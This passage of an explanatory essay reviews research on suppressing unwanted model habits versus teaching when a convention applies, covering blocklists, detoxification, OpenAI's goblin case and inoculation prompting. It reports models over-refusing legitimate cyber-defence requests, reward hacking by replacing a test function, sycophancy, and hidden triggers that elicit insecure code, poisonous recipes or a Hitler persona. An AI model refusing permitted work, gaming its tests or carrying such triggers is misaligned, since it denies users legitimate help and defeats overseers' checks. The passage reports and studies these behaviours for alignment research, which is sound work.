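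They ran a second test on Qwen3.5-4B, appending words such as slurs and sexual terms to 20 harmless requests that it almost never refused. Refusals were 37 points higher than with neutral words. This is weaker evidence of a reaction to vocabulary alone, because the model treated the extra word as part of what the user wanted in nearly all its refusals. A person who received a recipe request ending in a slur might also wonder what the sender meant.

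*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from an authorised cyber-defence competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. The paper calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But the same figures imply that only about one request in twenty contained such a word, and that these requests made up about an eighth of the refusals, so most of the refusals would have happened even if the words had made no difference.

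### Blocklists, detoxification and dialect

Suppression can also begin before a model is trained. When Google researchers built C4, a collection of 365 million web documents for training language models, they threw out every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what the list had removed. Only 31% of a sample of the discarded pages belonged to groups that were mostly sexual. Other groups dealt with medicine, science, law and politics.

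The losses also fell unevenly across varieties of English. Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate the dialect of each page and found that the blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. The software was trained on tweets, so its figures for web pages are approximate. African American English made up 0.07% of what was left. These figures imply that it would have been about 0.11% without the blocklist, which therefore worsened an existing shortage.

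Developers in this period also tried to "detoxify" models that had already learned from abusive text. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, applied four such methods to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured the effect of several of these methods using perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing among. Higher perplexity means the model predicts a text less well. Before detoxification, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on harmless tweets in African American English as on versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English. One method, at a strong setting, raised that ratio to almost 400.

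Xu and colleagues traced the problem to the examples from which these methods learn to recognize abuse. People who don't know African American English often label harmless text in it as toxic. Words such as "gay" and "Muslim" also appear often in real abuse, because much of it is aimed at minorities. A program trained on these labels learns to treat the dialect and the group names as signs of abuse, so the detoxified model avoids them along with the abuse itself.

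Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirect evidence of how well it reads. Xu and colleagues also had people compare continuations of half-finished tweets. The detoxified models were less abusive than the original but strayed from the topic more, especially when the tweet was in African American English. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) likewise found that detoxification damaged the modelling of African American English more than that of White-aligned English. Even after detoxification, prompts in African American English drew more toxic continuations.

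GPT-2 is now outdated, and the evidence from later systems is more mixed. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models, the programs that score responses during preference training. On average, they were 4 points less accurate at picking the better response when rule-based software had converted the text into African American English. All 17 also gave higher scores to responses in the original mainstream English than to the converted ones.

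But when Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts that people had written, nine of the reward models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher and two showed no reliable difference. Speakers had rated the output of one of the conversion tools as only moderately natural, so the reward models may have been penalising awkward writing as well as dialect in the converted texts. The test on human-written pairs is also limited, because the researchers had to score them without any prompt. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more often when a prompt stated the user's identity, but less often when its wording imitated a dialect.

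Suppression can also leave the unwanted behaviour in place in a less recognisable form. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained further on human feedback. This training weakened the stereotypes the model expressed when a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but not those it expressed when a prompt used their dialect without mentioning them. A developer who checked only for statements about race would have missed the remaining stereotypes.

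### Missing abuse that uses no bad words

HateCheck and its multilingual successor test for both false alarms and missed abuse. They are collections of hateful and harmless texts, many of which look alike. The harmless texts include quotations of hate speech made to condemn it and, in English, slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Some of the hateful texts contain no slur, swear word or open insult.

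*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open systems on these texts in eleven languages. The table gives the results for English and for Hindi in Latin script, which is how people often type it.

| | English: harmless texts flagged | English: implicit hate missed | Hindi: harmless texts flagged | Hindi: implicit hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
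| **Word list** | 53% | 61% | 0% | 100% |
| **Toxicity classifier** | 52% | 42% | 58% | 19% |
| **Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters** | 41% | 15% | 23% | 72% |
| **Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters** | 26% | 9% | 20% | 77% |
| **PolyGuard** | 61% | 1% | 57% | 40% |

As expected from the argument against suppression, the word list flags more than half of the harmless English texts and still misses most of the implicit hate. Sabadin and colleagues had left very common words out of the list. Putting them back reduced the misses to 46% but raised the false alarms to 70%. The Hindi list matched nothing because it was in a different script from the texts.

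The larger Qwen3Guard, a language model trained to judge whether content is safe, makes far fewer errors of both kinds in English than the word list does, so it must be responding to more than the words that hateful and harmless texts share. Earlier results on HateCheck suggest that a system can tell wanted from unwanted text containing the same word if it was trained on enough of both. The systems in that study classified most friendly uses of slurs as hateful, but they handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, presumably because their training data contained plenty of it.

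The premise about surface features is therefore true of blocklists and less true of trained filters, though these still need much improvement. Sabadin and colleagues measured ranking as the chance that a system scores a random hateful text higher than a random harmless one. The best English result was 0.87, where a coin toss would give 0.5. Native speakers scored 0.99 on a comparable measure. For Arabic and Hindi, no guard model scored above 0.59, and making Qwen3Guard larger hardly helped. The guard models were designed to judge requests to a chatbot, so a filter built to detect hate speech might do better. Two of the researchers also work for a company that builds moderation systems.

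Some messages cannot be judged from their words alone. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of a child who receives the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an unknown adult or from an older sibling planning a surprise present. A filter given only the sentence has to block it in both cases or allow it in both.

### Telling a model not to use a word

The easiest form of suppression is a line in a prompt. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) studied it with Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word for others to guess without using a set of related words. The researchers gave 194 Italian cards to two open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b, and told them to avoid the forbidden words and anything with the same root. Gemma followed the rules on 91.2% of the cards and gpt-oss on 97.4%, though gpt-oss fell to 72.2% with reasoning switched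 off.

In Taboo, a description has to avoid the forbidden words and still let someone guess the target word. People guessed 23% of the target words when the ban was in the prompt, and 38% when software blocked the forbidden words as the model wrote. Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given an instruction is cautious and says too little, while blocking forces it to find a precise alternative. The percentages are consistent with 15 correct guesses out of 64 and 24 out of 63, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The study also has no human guesses for descriptions written without a ban, and when models did the guessing, a ban made little overall difference. The study therefore shows that models can usually avoid a few words on request, but doesn't establish what their descriptions lose as a result.

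One version of the blocking software used a surface rule that blocked too much. It blocked every token (a word or piece of a word from which a model builds its text) that shared a beginning with any forbidden word. One card forbade the Italian exclamation "per la miseria". Because "per" and "la" are also the ordinary words for "for" and "the", the software blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles. A second version avoided this by waiting for a complete word before checking it.

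Instructions tend to fail where the forbidden word is the obvious one to use. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, 2,500 prompts with one-word answers and told it not to give the expected answer, as in asking for the capital of France without "Paris". If P₀ is the probability of that answer when there is no ban, this formula fits the rate at which the model broke the ban:

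P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 × P₀))

The formula gives about 5% when P₀ is close to 0, 17% when it is one half, and 45% when it is close to 1. In 27% of the prompts where the ban failed, naming the word had made it more probable than it was without any instruction. The test is severe because the model had to answer in exactly one word and the ban ruled out the best one. Ordinary writing usually allows another wording. Still, the pattern is awkward for anyone relying on a prompt to remove a habit, since a habit is something the model was already likely to do.

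A model can also avoid a word but still convey the idea. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, told models to avoid certain concepts. The models left out the words, but their text stayed closer in meaning to the forbidden concept than text from prompts that never mentioned it. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the developer wanted. A description of a kitchen that mentions chopping boards but no knives follows an instruction not to mention knives, but not an instruction to keep the reader from thinking of them.

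Style is harder to ban than vocabulary because no list of words captures it. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) studied a companion chatbot whose prompt forbade poetic language and named particular words. Those words were 9 to 15 times rarer per character than in text the same model wrote without the ban. The prompt also forbade ellipses, but they still appeared in 13% of one type of reply. The comparison covers a single model and two different kinds of writing, so something other than the ban may explain some of the difference.

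The best evidence that suppression can spare legitimate uses comes from work on clichés. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found in *Antislop* that the name "Elara" was about 85,000 times as common in one model's fiction as in human writing. Their software lets the model finish a banned phrase, goes back to where the phrase began, and multiplies the probability of the phrase's first token by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban. The model then chooses again.

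Suppose "tapestry" is on the list, s is 0.2, and a user asks for an essay about tapestry weaving. The multiplier is 0.01, which cuts the word's probability from 0.99 to 0.0099. The next candidate, "mural", has a probability of 0.0005, so "tapestry" is still by far the most likely word and the model can write the essay. In a story where several words would do, the same multiplier usually leads the model to choose another word. With s at 0.4, the software removed about 90% of the banned phrases from ordinary stories but let the model use them when a prompt asked for them. By contrast, a crude ban on the opening tokens of 8,000 phrases reduced the model's score for writing quality from 68 to 28 out of 100.

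This is a counterexample to the claim that suppression must either lose good uses or miss bad ones. It works because the ban is no longer absolute. A listed word gets through if the context calls for it strongly enough, so the software relies on what the model has already learned about when the word belongs. The condition in this test was easy because the prompt spelled out the phrase to use. Paech and colleagues warn that such lists could suppress legitimate dialects and minority styles, and they recommend that a person review any list before use.

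### OpenAI's goblins

A model that never learned where a habit belongs can repeat it everywhere, and the developer may then have to suppress it in a hurry, as happened to OpenAI. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in late 2025, and mentions of "gremlin" by 52%. The words appeared mostly in metaphors. A single mention was harmless, but over several versions of the model, users and staff began to notice how many there were.

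One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was "Nerdy", whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so these mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

OpenAI found the cause in the reinforcement learning that had shaped this personality, which included a reward meant to encourage a nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied it only when the Nerdy prompt was present, so in principle the model could have learned to mention goblins only with that prompt.

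OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. To use invented figures, if training had tripled the rate from 2 to 6 mentions per hundred Nerdy answers, it would also have roughly tripled a rate of 2 per ten thousand elsewhere. This spread of a behaviour beyond the condition under which a developer trained it is called leakage. The rate without the prompt stayed much lower, but the other personalities and the default produced 97.5% of the responses.

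According to OpenAI, some of the model's own answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, later became training examples, and each round reinforced the habit whichever personality was in use. The account mentions no training at this stage that discouraged goblins outside Nerdy, and OpenAI had never intended to teach the habit at all. The case shows that rewarding a behavior under one condition does not confine it to that condition. It is weaker evidence about what happens when a developer deliberately trains a model to show a behavior under one condition and avoid it under others.

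OpenAI's remedies were mostly suppression. In March 2026 it retired the Nerdy personality. It also removed the reward and filtered training data that contained creature words. A search of the data found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were also symptoms, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A filter that removed every creature word would have removed those uses too, and only someone who looked at how the texts used the word could have known that this was a mistake.

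OpenAI had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins even more than GPT-5.4 had, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids talk of goblins, the other creatures above and animals in general "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The exception is needed because a programmer may be writing a game with trolls in it, but it leaves the model to judge what is relevant.

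OpenAI does not report how many mentions of goblins the filter and the instruction removed, or whether they prevented any useful answers. But adding a line of text was sensible because the model was nearly ready for release and retraining would have taken far longer. Few people who ask for help with code will miss animal metaphors, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to run Codex without the instruction.

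### When suppression is the better choice

Some readings have no legitimate use in a particular product. Suppose a payments app asks whether to send £500 and the customer types "no, please, don't trouble yourself". A model familiar with polite refusal might take this as an invitation to insist. But even customers who politely refuse food they want don't expect an app to move their money after they have said no, so the developer can rule out that reading completely without losing anything useful.

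Suppression also has an advantage when anyone can fake the condition. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, the effect of alarming words persisted even when the prompt said the work was authorised. This frustrates honest defenders, but an attacker can type the same sentence. Even if 99 of every 100 people who claim authorisation are telling the truth, helping all of them is the wrong policy when one misuse does more than 99 times as much harm as one needless refusal.

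This is a reason to suppress the dangerous act rather than the words associated with it. An attacker who can lie about authorisation can also avoid the word "payload", so banning words would mainly inconvenience people who had no reason to disguise their requests. Developers can still use conditions that they can verify, such as the confirmed identities in the customer-service test.

The remaining case is the one in which legitimate uses exist but are rare. Let ℓ be the share of inputs to which the convention applies. A model that never follows it gets all of those inputs wrong and everything else right. Now let h be how often a model with conditional training follows the convention where it applies, and f how often it does so where it doesn't. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the conditional model makes fewer of them only when:

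ℓ × h > (1 − ℓ) × f

Llama 3 with preference training on taarof had an h of 0.79 and an f of about 0.30. With those rates, it would beat a model that never used taarof only if the custom applied in more than about 28% of situations, a threshold easily met in Iran but very unlikely to be met in Leeds.

The standard is stricter for dates at the Leeds clinic. If 2% of patients write the month first, a flat rule that the day comes first misreads 2% of the ambiguous dates. To do better, even a model that recognised all of those patients would have to misread fewer than about one in fifty of the other patients' dates. If a missed appointment with one of the 2% did ten times as much harm as any other mistake, the model could misread up to about one in five of the other patients' dates and still do better than the rule.

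## Teaching the condition

The argument against suppression still depends on its fourth premise, that a model can learn to tell well enough when a convention applies. Researchers have tested this mostly on how models write or act, such as using a particular language or style, or cheating habitually. Only a few of their experiments measure how models read.

### Labelling the training text

The simplest method is to tell the model during training what kind of text it is looking at. In 2019 Nitish Keskar and colleagues trained a model called CTRL on documents that each began with a control code, a short label such as "Wikipedia" or "Reviews". The model learned to predict every word from the code as well as from the words before it:

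P(text | code) = P(word₁ | code) × P(word₂ | code, word₁) × …

A user who began a prompt with "Reviews" got text that read like a review. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues applied the idea to undesirable text in pretraining data. C4's builders had removed such text, but Korbak's group kept it and used software to tag each passage as good or bad. The model learned from both kinds, and its users asked only for the good kind. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes a related method that steers a model with labels for how its answers will be evaluated, but tests it in only two small experiments.

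A "day first" label on every British document would work the same way. But few documents come with one, and somebody has to supply the label again when the model is in use. The travel agency in Leeds can put it in a system prompt, but a general assistant has to infer it from what the user writes.

### Pairing similar inputs with different answers

A developer can get a model to infer the condition by training it on inputs that look alike but call for different responses. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, built an extreme case from 12,000 requests for code. Half contained an odd string of characters and were paired with insecure code, while the rest lacked the string and were paired with secure code. The trained model gave harmful answers when the string was present and normal ones when it wasn't.

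An odd string is an easy condition to learn because it appears nowhere else. When the condition depends on meaning, the trained behavior is more likely to spread to related inputs. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no harmful answers to ordinary questions, including one from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were harmful, and when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. The harmless recipes had taught the model not to extend the behavior to other foods, but the training data had no harmless examples about fishing or the sea.

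The model learns an even looser condition when the negative examples differ from the positive ones in every respect. In another experiment, the group trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat. With 20% insecure code, the model gave harmful answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answers as a Python string, the rate was 22.3%, even though the questions had nothing to do with programming.

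Developers also create false conditions by accident. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces odd behaviour in finished models to unbalanced or underspecified batches of training data. For example, one model rejects true facts when a question comes in a particular format. Presumably, one batch paired that format with false statements and no other batch corrected the association.

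### Learning a new word for a style

In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025) avoided leakage by leaving nearly all of the model unchanged. They added the word "~short" to the vocabulary of Mistral 7B, a small open model, and trained only the 4,096 numbers that represent that word. The training data was about a thousand questions that ended with "Give me a ~short answer", paired with answers of under 50 words. A second word, "~kidmode", stood for answers that a schoolchild could follow.

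| | Average length with "~short" | Suitability for children with "~kidmode" (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified model** | 303 words | 3.0 |
| **Ordinary written instruction** | 55 words | 6.9 |
| **Learned word** | 53 words | 6.1 |
| **Both learned words together** | 82 words | 4.1 |
| **Training examples** | 41 words | 7.5 |

Nothing else in the model changes, so its answers to questions without the new word stay as they were. Fine-tuning on the same training answers changes the model's default, so a user can't turn the style off by leaving out a word.

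An ordinary instruction worked about as well as a learned word for controlling length and better for writing for children, so a learned word is mainly useful for a style that is hard to describe. The two learned words also interfered with each other, which would be a problem for a text that follows several conventions at once. Like a control code, a learned word works only if someone includes it.

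### Inoculation prompting

Sometimes the only available examples of a useful skill also show a trait that the developer doesn't want. Two groups published a remedy in 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects the examples, unwanted trait included.
2. The developer adds a prompt to each that asks for the unwanted trait.
3. The model trains on the examples with that prompt in place.
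4. The developer removes the prompt before anyone uses the model.

Tan and colleagues illustrate this with maths answers written both in Spanish and in capital letters. They wanted GPT-4.1 to learn the capitals but not the Spanish, so they put "You always speak in Spanish" in front of every example. When they removed that prompt after training, the model often used capitals but almost never Spanish. Asking for capitals during training had the opposite result. In a second test, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training, the model used Spanish about 60% of the time and French about 40%. When the Spanish examples included the prompt during training, the model reliably used French.

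Their explanation is that the prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change. Suppose, as a simplification, that the choice between Spanish and English depends on a single score, z, and the probability of Spanish is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Each Spanish example then raises z in proportion to 1 − p, so examples the model already expected barely change it. Without a prompt, p might be 0.01, so 1 − p would be 0.99. With the prompt, p might be 0.98, so 1 − p would be 0.02 and each example would raise z about fifty times less. The prompt doesn't mention capitals, so they remain improbable, and the model learns them as strongly as it would without the prompt.

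The groups also used the method against more serious traits. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues found that the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated this effect for three datasets. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a fall in such behaviour from about 7% of answers to 0.2–0.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in their *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model entirely on programs that cheated by passing only the test shown. With two of the four prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often than it had before training. Anthropic has since used the method in training some of its Claude models.

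### Why the prompt has to fit the trait

If the explanation is right, a prompt that doesn't make the trait more probable should have no effect, and most of the 2025 results fit this prediction. One prompt that worked on insecure code told the model that its code often has a subtle error. A placebo with nearly the same wording, but no mention of errors, had no effect. Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also worked poorly. In four of their five tests, prompts that brought out the trait more strongly before training worked better as inoculations, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

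Tan and colleagues also created their own fitting prompts by teaching a small model to associate "You are Bob" with answers in Spanish and "You are Alice" with answers in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect.

Other results fit the explanation less well. In the fifth of those tests, none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat, yet they worked as inoculations. Adding the prompts to clean examples did not significantly harm the skills being taught, although one might expect harm from telling a model to cheat and then training it on honest work. In *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?*, a member of the project suggests that the prompt works because it asks for worse behaviour than the examples contain, so training does not push the model to cheat more.

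Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated and extended seven of the 2025 experiments and found that irrelevant sentences, such as one about honey never spoiling, sometimes also suppressed a trait. Any sentence that appears in every training example can become part of the condition, and what the model learned alongside it then fades when the sentence is removed. A relevant prompt does more than an irrelevant one in most tests, but some of its measured benefit comes from removing a familiar sentence.

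The same process can remove traits that the developer wanted to keep. When Riché and Warncke trained a model on French answers written in capitals, with one fixed prompt intended to remove the capitals, the French almost disappeared too. Rewording the prompt in thousands of ways brought the French back, because the model could no longer learn to use French only in response to one particular wording. In most of their other experiments, rewording brought back the unwanted trait along with the wanted one.

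### Prompts that bring the trait back

Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. *Steering RL Training* describes a coding task in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, could earn full marks by replacing the function that tested its work. Without any intervention, the trained model did this 79% of the time. With inoculation, the model rarely cheated after some runs and nearly always cheated after others. The prompt that prevented cheating best also did the most harm to the model's programming ability. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two other small models cheated in almost every attempt during training with an inoculation prompt, but almost never cheated once the prompt was removed.

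A more worrying limit for teaching a convention is that the wrong prompts can trigger the trait. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31% of its answers to questions in the same format as those 90. They then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave that name at most 1% of the time when the prompt was absent, but restoring it raised the rate to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" raised the rate to 90% in some models and left it at zero in others. Even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters", models called themselves Hitler at a substantial rate.

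So the models had tied the behaviour partly to the sentence's form, not just its meaning. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that prompts revive a trait more strongly the closer they are to the training prompt in the model's internal activations, and that this closeness predicts the effect better than textual similarity does. Inventing a special token for the condition doesn't necessarily help either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model a "quarantine" token and put it in front of risky advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers was 0.21 by default and 0.51 when the system prompt said, without using the token, that the model was in quarantine mode.

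These results depend on the prompt's wording and on which model wrote the training answers. A differently worded prompt suppressed the Hitler persona in every run, and only near copies of that prompt revived it. In another test, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 had written the false answers itself, prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer triggered broader misbehaviour. The exact training prompt still triggered it in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the false answers.

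### Clean examples and hidden words

Ordinary inoculation puts the same prompt on every training example, so the model gets no examples of what to do when the prompt is missing. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) adds such examples through a method called stratified inoculation. The method gives varied prompts to a small set of clean examples, which show only the wanted trait. These prompts include neutral ones, irrelevant ones and ones that forbid the unwanted trait. All the other examples keep the inoculation prompt. In the main version, clean examples make up 5% of the data, but repeating them raises their share of training to a quarter.

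Across six pairs of traits, stratified inoculation always leaked less than ordinary inoculation and on average kept more of the wanted trait. It still did better on both measures when the two methods used the same examples, repeated equally often, and differed only in which prompts the clean examples carried, so the prompts matter as well as the extra clean data. For one unwanted trait, a poetic style, giving all the clean examples the same neutral prompt increased leakage, while varied prompts reduced it.

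Leakage rose substantially when examples with the unwanted trait were mistakenly sorted with the clean ones, but hardly changed when clean examples were mistakenly given the inoculation prompt. The clean examples also had to show the wanted behaviour. In the test with French and capitals, clean answers in plain English kept the model from writing in capitals, but it used little more French than before training.

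Stratified inoculation doesn't stop a user from asking for the trait outright. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replace the English inoculation prompt with a learned token, which they delete before release so that nobody can type it. They tested models with 27 to 32 billion parameters. After stratified training on reckless sports advice, Qwen gave misaligned answers 32% of the time when a user typed the inoculation prompt, compared with 0.1% after training with the hidden token.

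With the hidden token, though, one of the three models, OLMo, lost part of the wanted trait. The method also failed on sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem. Qwen agreed 27% of the time, compared with 18% after stratified inoculation and 30% with no inoculation. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* argues that this trait is hard to inoculate against because the model has to find the right answer as well as stop agreeing.

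Tying a habit to a token that users cannot enter is useful when the habit has no legitimate use. It does not suit most conventions, because a customer in Chicago should get the month-first reading of a date just by writing from Chicago.

### A training set for month-first dates

Suppose a developer wants a model to read a date as month-first when the writer uses that order. The set below is small enough to check by hand and applies the lesson of the fish recipes and the clean examples.

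| | Who sends it | Message | Correct reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive 1** | Customer in Chicago | "I fly to Leeds on 04/05/2026" | 5 April |
| **Positive 2** | Customer in Denver | "The rent is due on 06/07/2026" | 7 June |
| **Positive 3** | Customer in Boston | "Please pay by 04/05/2026" | 5 April |
| **Near miss 1** | Customer in Leeds | "I fly to Chicago on 04/05/2026" | 4 May |
| **Near miss 2** | Customer in Leeds | "I don't write dates the American way. The rent is due on 06/07/2026" | 6 July |
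| **Near miss 3** | Customer in Boston | "My landlord in Leeds wrote, 'Please pay by 04/05/2026'" | 4 May |
| **No cue 1** | Unknown | "Please pay by 04/05/2026" | 4 May or 5 April |
| **No cue 2** | Unknown | "Please pay by 05/05/2026" | 5 May |

Each near miss repeats the digits of a positive example and still contains something American. The second is included because, in the Hitler experiment, a prompt with the opposite meaning worked as a trigger. The last example, 05/05, is the same day in either order, so it keeps the model from treating every date without a cue as ambiguous.

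A model could learn any of several rules from this set. The next table shows how many examples each rule gets right.

| Rule | Positives | Near misses | No cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always read the month first** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 2 |
| **Month first if anything American is mentioned, otherwise leave the order open** | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
| **Use the order of the sender's country, or leave it open if unknown** | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 |
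| **Use the order of whoever wrote the date, or leave it open if unknown** | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 |

All four rules fit the positive examples perfectly, so training on those alone doesn't discourage the model from reading every date month first. Adding the cases without cues rules that out but leaves the other three rules tied. If the developer stopped there, the model could learn to read a Leeds customer's date month first because the customer mentioned a flight to Chicago. The near misses separate these three rules, though only one near miss, the landlord's message, separates the last two.

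A real training set would need thousands of examples, with the cities, digits and wording varied so that the model doesn't learn to treat any one of them as the condition. American cities should be about as common in the near misses as in the positives. The developer should check the labels, since a few near misses wrongly labelled as month first would teach the mistake they are meant to prevent. The test should use whole kinds of near miss that were left out of training, such as a Chicago employee who fills in a British form. Otherwise a high score may only mean that the model has memorised the kinds it trained on.

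### From writing to reading

These methods could plausibly work for reading, because training acts on a model's outputs and a different reading usually leads to a different output. The training update is calculated the same way whether the improbable output is a Spanish word or the name of a month.

An experiment by Wichers and colleagues tests reading directly. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, on data where every review that mentioned the ambience was favourable and every other review was not. They then tested it on reviews with the opposite pattern, which a model that relied on mentions of ambience would misjudge. Adding a prompt during training to score reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the false cue. Precise prompts worked better than vague ones, and prompts about a different topic, such as food, did much worse.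 This is encouraging for the date example, where a mention of Chicago is the same sort of misleading cue. But the model only had to learn to ignore a cue, which is easier than learning which of several cues to trust.

Africa and Holmes have evidence that training in writing does not automatically carry over to reading. In a pilot study with two smaller models, they tested whether a word learned for a trait also let the model recognise that trait in text. Words trained on questions about example answers, such as whether a passage shows the trait or which of two shows more of it, nearly always passed. Words trained only on requests to write in that manner failed in 11 of 12 cases. Training changed only the word's own representation, so full fine-tuning might transfer better. Still, a developer who wants a model to read dates correctly should train it on reading dates rather than on writing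 them in the local style.

The conditions for reading conventions are also less obvious than those in most of these experiments. An inoculation prompt is a single sentence in a fixed place, but the only evidence of a user's date order may be a postcode, a word like "flat" or a date three messages back. The closest test of whether a model can learn to infer a condition is the training on taarof. It improved Llama 3's ability to tell when taarof applies, but the test was small and mostly measured the model's replies rather than how it read inputs.

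The fourth premise is therefore well supported for conditions stated in the prompt, but only partly for conditions a model must infer. None of these experiments trains a model to infer a reading convention from scattered cues and then tests it on near misses. The developer at the Leeds clinic would have to run that test before replacing the flat rule. They would also have to choose the test messages carefully, because the model that learned from poisoned fish recipes made no mistakes until somebody mentioned a fishing trip.

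## Whether models notice that an input is open

Some messages contain no cue to the writer's convention. If an unknown sender writes "Please pay by 04/05/2026", the date could mean 4 May or 5 April, and no amount of training would let a model tell which. An input is open if it is ambiguous or underspecified.

To handle an open input, a model has to detect that the input is open, list the possible readings, and adjust its response by asking, covering each reading or stating which one it has assumed. A model can have one of these three abilities without the others. For example, it might list both 4 May and 5 April when asked what the due date on an invoice could mean, yet tell a user who forwards the same invoice that payment is due on 4 May.

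### Detecting ambiguity on request

*Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) used AmbigQA to test whether models notice that a question is open. Sewon Min and colleagues built AmbigQA in 2020 from questions people had typed into Google. Annotators marked the questions that had more than one valid answer and rewrote each as several specific questions. For example, "Who played Annie?" has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions of the film.

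Su and Cardie took 1,000 of the questions, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear, and asked ten models whether each one was ambiguous. Eight of the models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions. But most also called many of the clear questions ambiguous, so the table gives the discrimination measure from the taarof test for six of the ten.

| | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Discrimination |
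|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4.1** | 76% | 52% | 0.24 |
| **GPT-4o** | 80% | 62% | 0.18 |
| **GPT-4** | 15% | 6% | 0.09 |
| **Claude Sonnet** | 55% | 30% | 0.24 |
| **Claude Haiku** | 69% | 62% | 0.07 |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 70% | 68% | 0.02 |

Across all ten models, discrimination averages only 0.12. GPT-4o recognised more of the ambiguous questions than any other model, but it also called 65% of the specific rewrites ambiguous, although annotators had written them to remove the ambiguity. Its high score on ambiguous questions is therefore due in large part to a tendency to call questions ambiguous whether or not they are.

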